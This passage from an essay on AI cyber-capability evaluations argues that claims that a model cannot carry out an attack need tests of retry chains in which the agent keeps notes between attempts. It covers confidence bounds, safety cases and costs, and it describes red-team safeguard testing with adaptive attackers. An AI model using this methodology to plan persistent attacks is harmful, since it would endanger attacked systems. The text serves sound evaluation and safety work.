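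| Report and test | Attempts | Limit per attempt | Memory between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 5 per flaw, in each of two versions | 300 turns | Not stated |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench (analyzing compiled programs) | 4 per challenge | Not stated | None, since the trials were independent |
| NIST, "The Last Ones" | 10 | 100 million tokens | Not stated |
| Irregular, three cyber suites | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

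When the reports omit what agents kept between attempts, the agents probably kept nothing, because evaluators normally start each attempt from a clean environment. But readers have to guess, and their guess determines whether they treat a failed test as evidence about a persistent attacker.

Anthropic's test has two versions. In one, the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the harness prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early without full success. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 out of 16 milestones in the first version and 12.61 in the second, while Opus 5 averaged 9.62 and 10.14. The comparison measures persistence within one conversation, with no reset and no notes, so it doesn't test a retry chain.

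Anthropic and OpenAI already test their safeguards against attackers that learn from failed attempts. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to Claude Opus 5, told it when a request had been blocked, and let it return to an earlier point to try something else. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adjust to its replies, and counted the defense as successful only if it held in all n attempts. The companies could also let the model learn from failed attempts when they test its own ability to carry out an attack, which they measure mainly through separate attempts in these reports.

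The reports describe failures more carefully. OpenAI calls its evaluation results a lower bound, because longer runs or different scaffolding might bring out more ability. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's suites, but neither company claims that it cannot solve them. Irregular writes only that the capabilities "we observed" did not extend to fully hardened targets.

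NIST likewise limits its statement about Kimi K3 to the tasks in ExploitBench, where the model did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 samples. If these were single attempts at 41 tasks drawn from a larger pool, the average success rate across that pool could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. At least one of ten fresh attempts could then succeed on up to 52% of the tasks.

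A result of zero successes can also go out of date quickly. No model had completed AISI's "Cooling Tower," a simulated attack on an industrial control system, until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that such jumps do not always require a new model release. When Opus 5 later failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about the model's ability to attack such systems on its own.

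### Cumulative testing with and without memory

The closest published proposal to the two-arm test comes from researchers at the security company Ethiack and the University of Notre Dame. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (May 2026) argued that evaluators of penetration-testing agents should report cumulative results over k runs at the same target, as well as the average per run. They reason that real testers assess a system repeatedly, and that different runs may find different weaknesses.

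Their method merges the findings from all the runs and counts each flaw once, so it can reveal differences between agents that have the same average per run. For example, if two agents each find five flaws per run and one finds the same five every time, its total after four runs is still five, while the other's could be as high as twenty.

Conde and colleagues suggest running such a series without memory, to isolate the benefit of varied behavior, and with memory, to see whether notes improve speed and coverage. They also suggest testing on targets that change between runs because the agent altered something or the owner fixed a flaw. Such tests would begin to make up for the lack of defenders in AISI's ranges.

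To use the proposal in an inability argument, the developer also has to report how often a whole series finds at least one usable flaw, which requires running many series, not just one long one. Coverage is the right measure for a company that wants to find all its weaknesses, but an attacker may need only one. Giving the two series the same first attempt and equal token budgets would make the comparison between them cleaner.

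Conde and colleagues also warn that when an evaluator has only a few runs, the lack of a statistically significant difference is not evidence that there is no difference. A developer who finds no significant benefit from notes in twenty pairs should not conclude that notes are harmless.

### Writing the claim

"0 of 30 attempts succeeded" may be true, but it doesn't tell the reader what the agent could remember, what it saw after failing, how long it had or what it was attacking. From the same test, a developer could write:

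> The agent made 30 separate attempts at this task on a private copy of the target, which we restored each time. It had 10 million tokens per attempt, saw the target's ordinary error messages, and kept no memory between attempts. All 30 attempts failed. At 95% confidence, the chance of success is below 9.5% for one such attempt and below 63% for ten. We did not test an agent that learns from its failures.

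This version is sound, but it is too weak to support an inability argument. After a two-arm test, the developer might be able to write:

> In August 2026 we ran 20 chains of ten attempts with this version of the model and this harness, on a private copy of the target that we restored each time. The agent had 50 million tokens per attempt, kept its own written notes, and saw only the target's error messages. No chain succeeded, and neither did any series of fresh attempts with the same total tokens. At 95% confidence, the chance that a chain succeeds within ten attempts is below 13.9%. No chain got past the third of ten stages or made progress after its fourth attempt. We make no claim about longer chains, other memory designs or later versions of the model.

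A 13.9% chance of serious harm is still far from inability. The developer can lower the figure by running more chains, or explain why the lack of progress after the fourth attempt makes later success unlikely. Both approaches show critics which part of the argument to challenge. Goemans and colleagues call a specific reason why a claim might fail a defeater, and ask developers to list the important ones. That list should include the possibility that an agent with better notes would succeed.

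Developers can also choose between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice using part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. Although that part had only seven components, reaching about 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each, assuming that the components were independent and all had to hold.

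The chain test would be one such component, so 95% confidence in its result may not be enough. If the developer uses statistical confidence as a rough stand-in for belief in the component and requires 99.3%, the bound from twenty failed chains rises from 13.9% to 22%. Lowering it to 13.9% again would take 34 failed chains.

### Are chains worth testing?

Some developers may object to the cost of chains, but it is small for a company that trains frontier models. Twenty pairs of ten attempts would cost about $3,800 at the roughly $10 that AISI spent on an average attempt at its cyber tasks, and about $64,000 at $168 per attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Anthropic already ran 410 attempts per model on ExploitBench alone.

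Sharing first attempts across methods and stopping at the first success can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Bai and colleagues compared five methods on 2,220 cases with 16,946 attempts, whereas six separate attempts per method and case would have required 66,600. The saving is much smaller where an inability argument is plausible, because most chains will fail and run to their limit. Evaluators can save money there by running chains only on the tasks that matter most to the argument and skipping any task that fresh attempts already solve.

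Time is the more serious limit. Different chains can run in parallel, but the attempts within a chain must run one after another. If each attempt takes 15 hours, a chain of ten takes about six days and a chain of a hundred takes about two months. A developer may not be able to wait that long before a release. But an attacker running one chain faces the same delay, so a claim limited to what an agent can do in a week may still be useful if the developer later repeats the test with longer chains.

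A deeper objection is that no test can cover every memory design. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. They add that a model with some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might learn the rest from text in its context, which is where an agent's notes go.

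This is a good reason to name the memory design in the claim, but not to leave memory out of the test. Testing without memory is also a test of one particular design, and probably a weak one. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that for human misuse, evaluators only have to bring out more of the model's ability than attackers could. A developer that keeps its model's weights private might do this by testing several strong memory designs and having a skilled person rewrite the prompt between attempts.

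If the weights are public, attackers can build any memory they like and keep improving it for years. The developer then needs a much wider margin, such as a finding that chains stall at an early stage with every memory design the evaluators try. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend conservative capability thresholds, so that an unexpected improvement in the real world does not immediately make a model dangerous.

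Finally, when notes can do little more than rule out dead ends, a developer can reasonably argue that a large enough number of fresh attempts provides sufficient margin, and that an agent that fails a thousand times from scratch would also fail in ten tries with notes. In the fifty-route example, a perfect record of failures only halved the average number of attempts.

The argument fails when an agent can save partial progress. On the ten-stage task, a thousand fresh attempts have a 0.6% chance of producing a success, but ten attempts with saved progress are as likely to succeed as about 5,600 fresh ones. Feedback can make a similar difference, as it did for Qwen3 Max on the medical tasks in the Seq@K study. A developer who relies on fresh attempts for margin therefore has to show that the task offers little partial progress to save and little feedback to learn from. The most direct way to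 find out is to run some retry chains.
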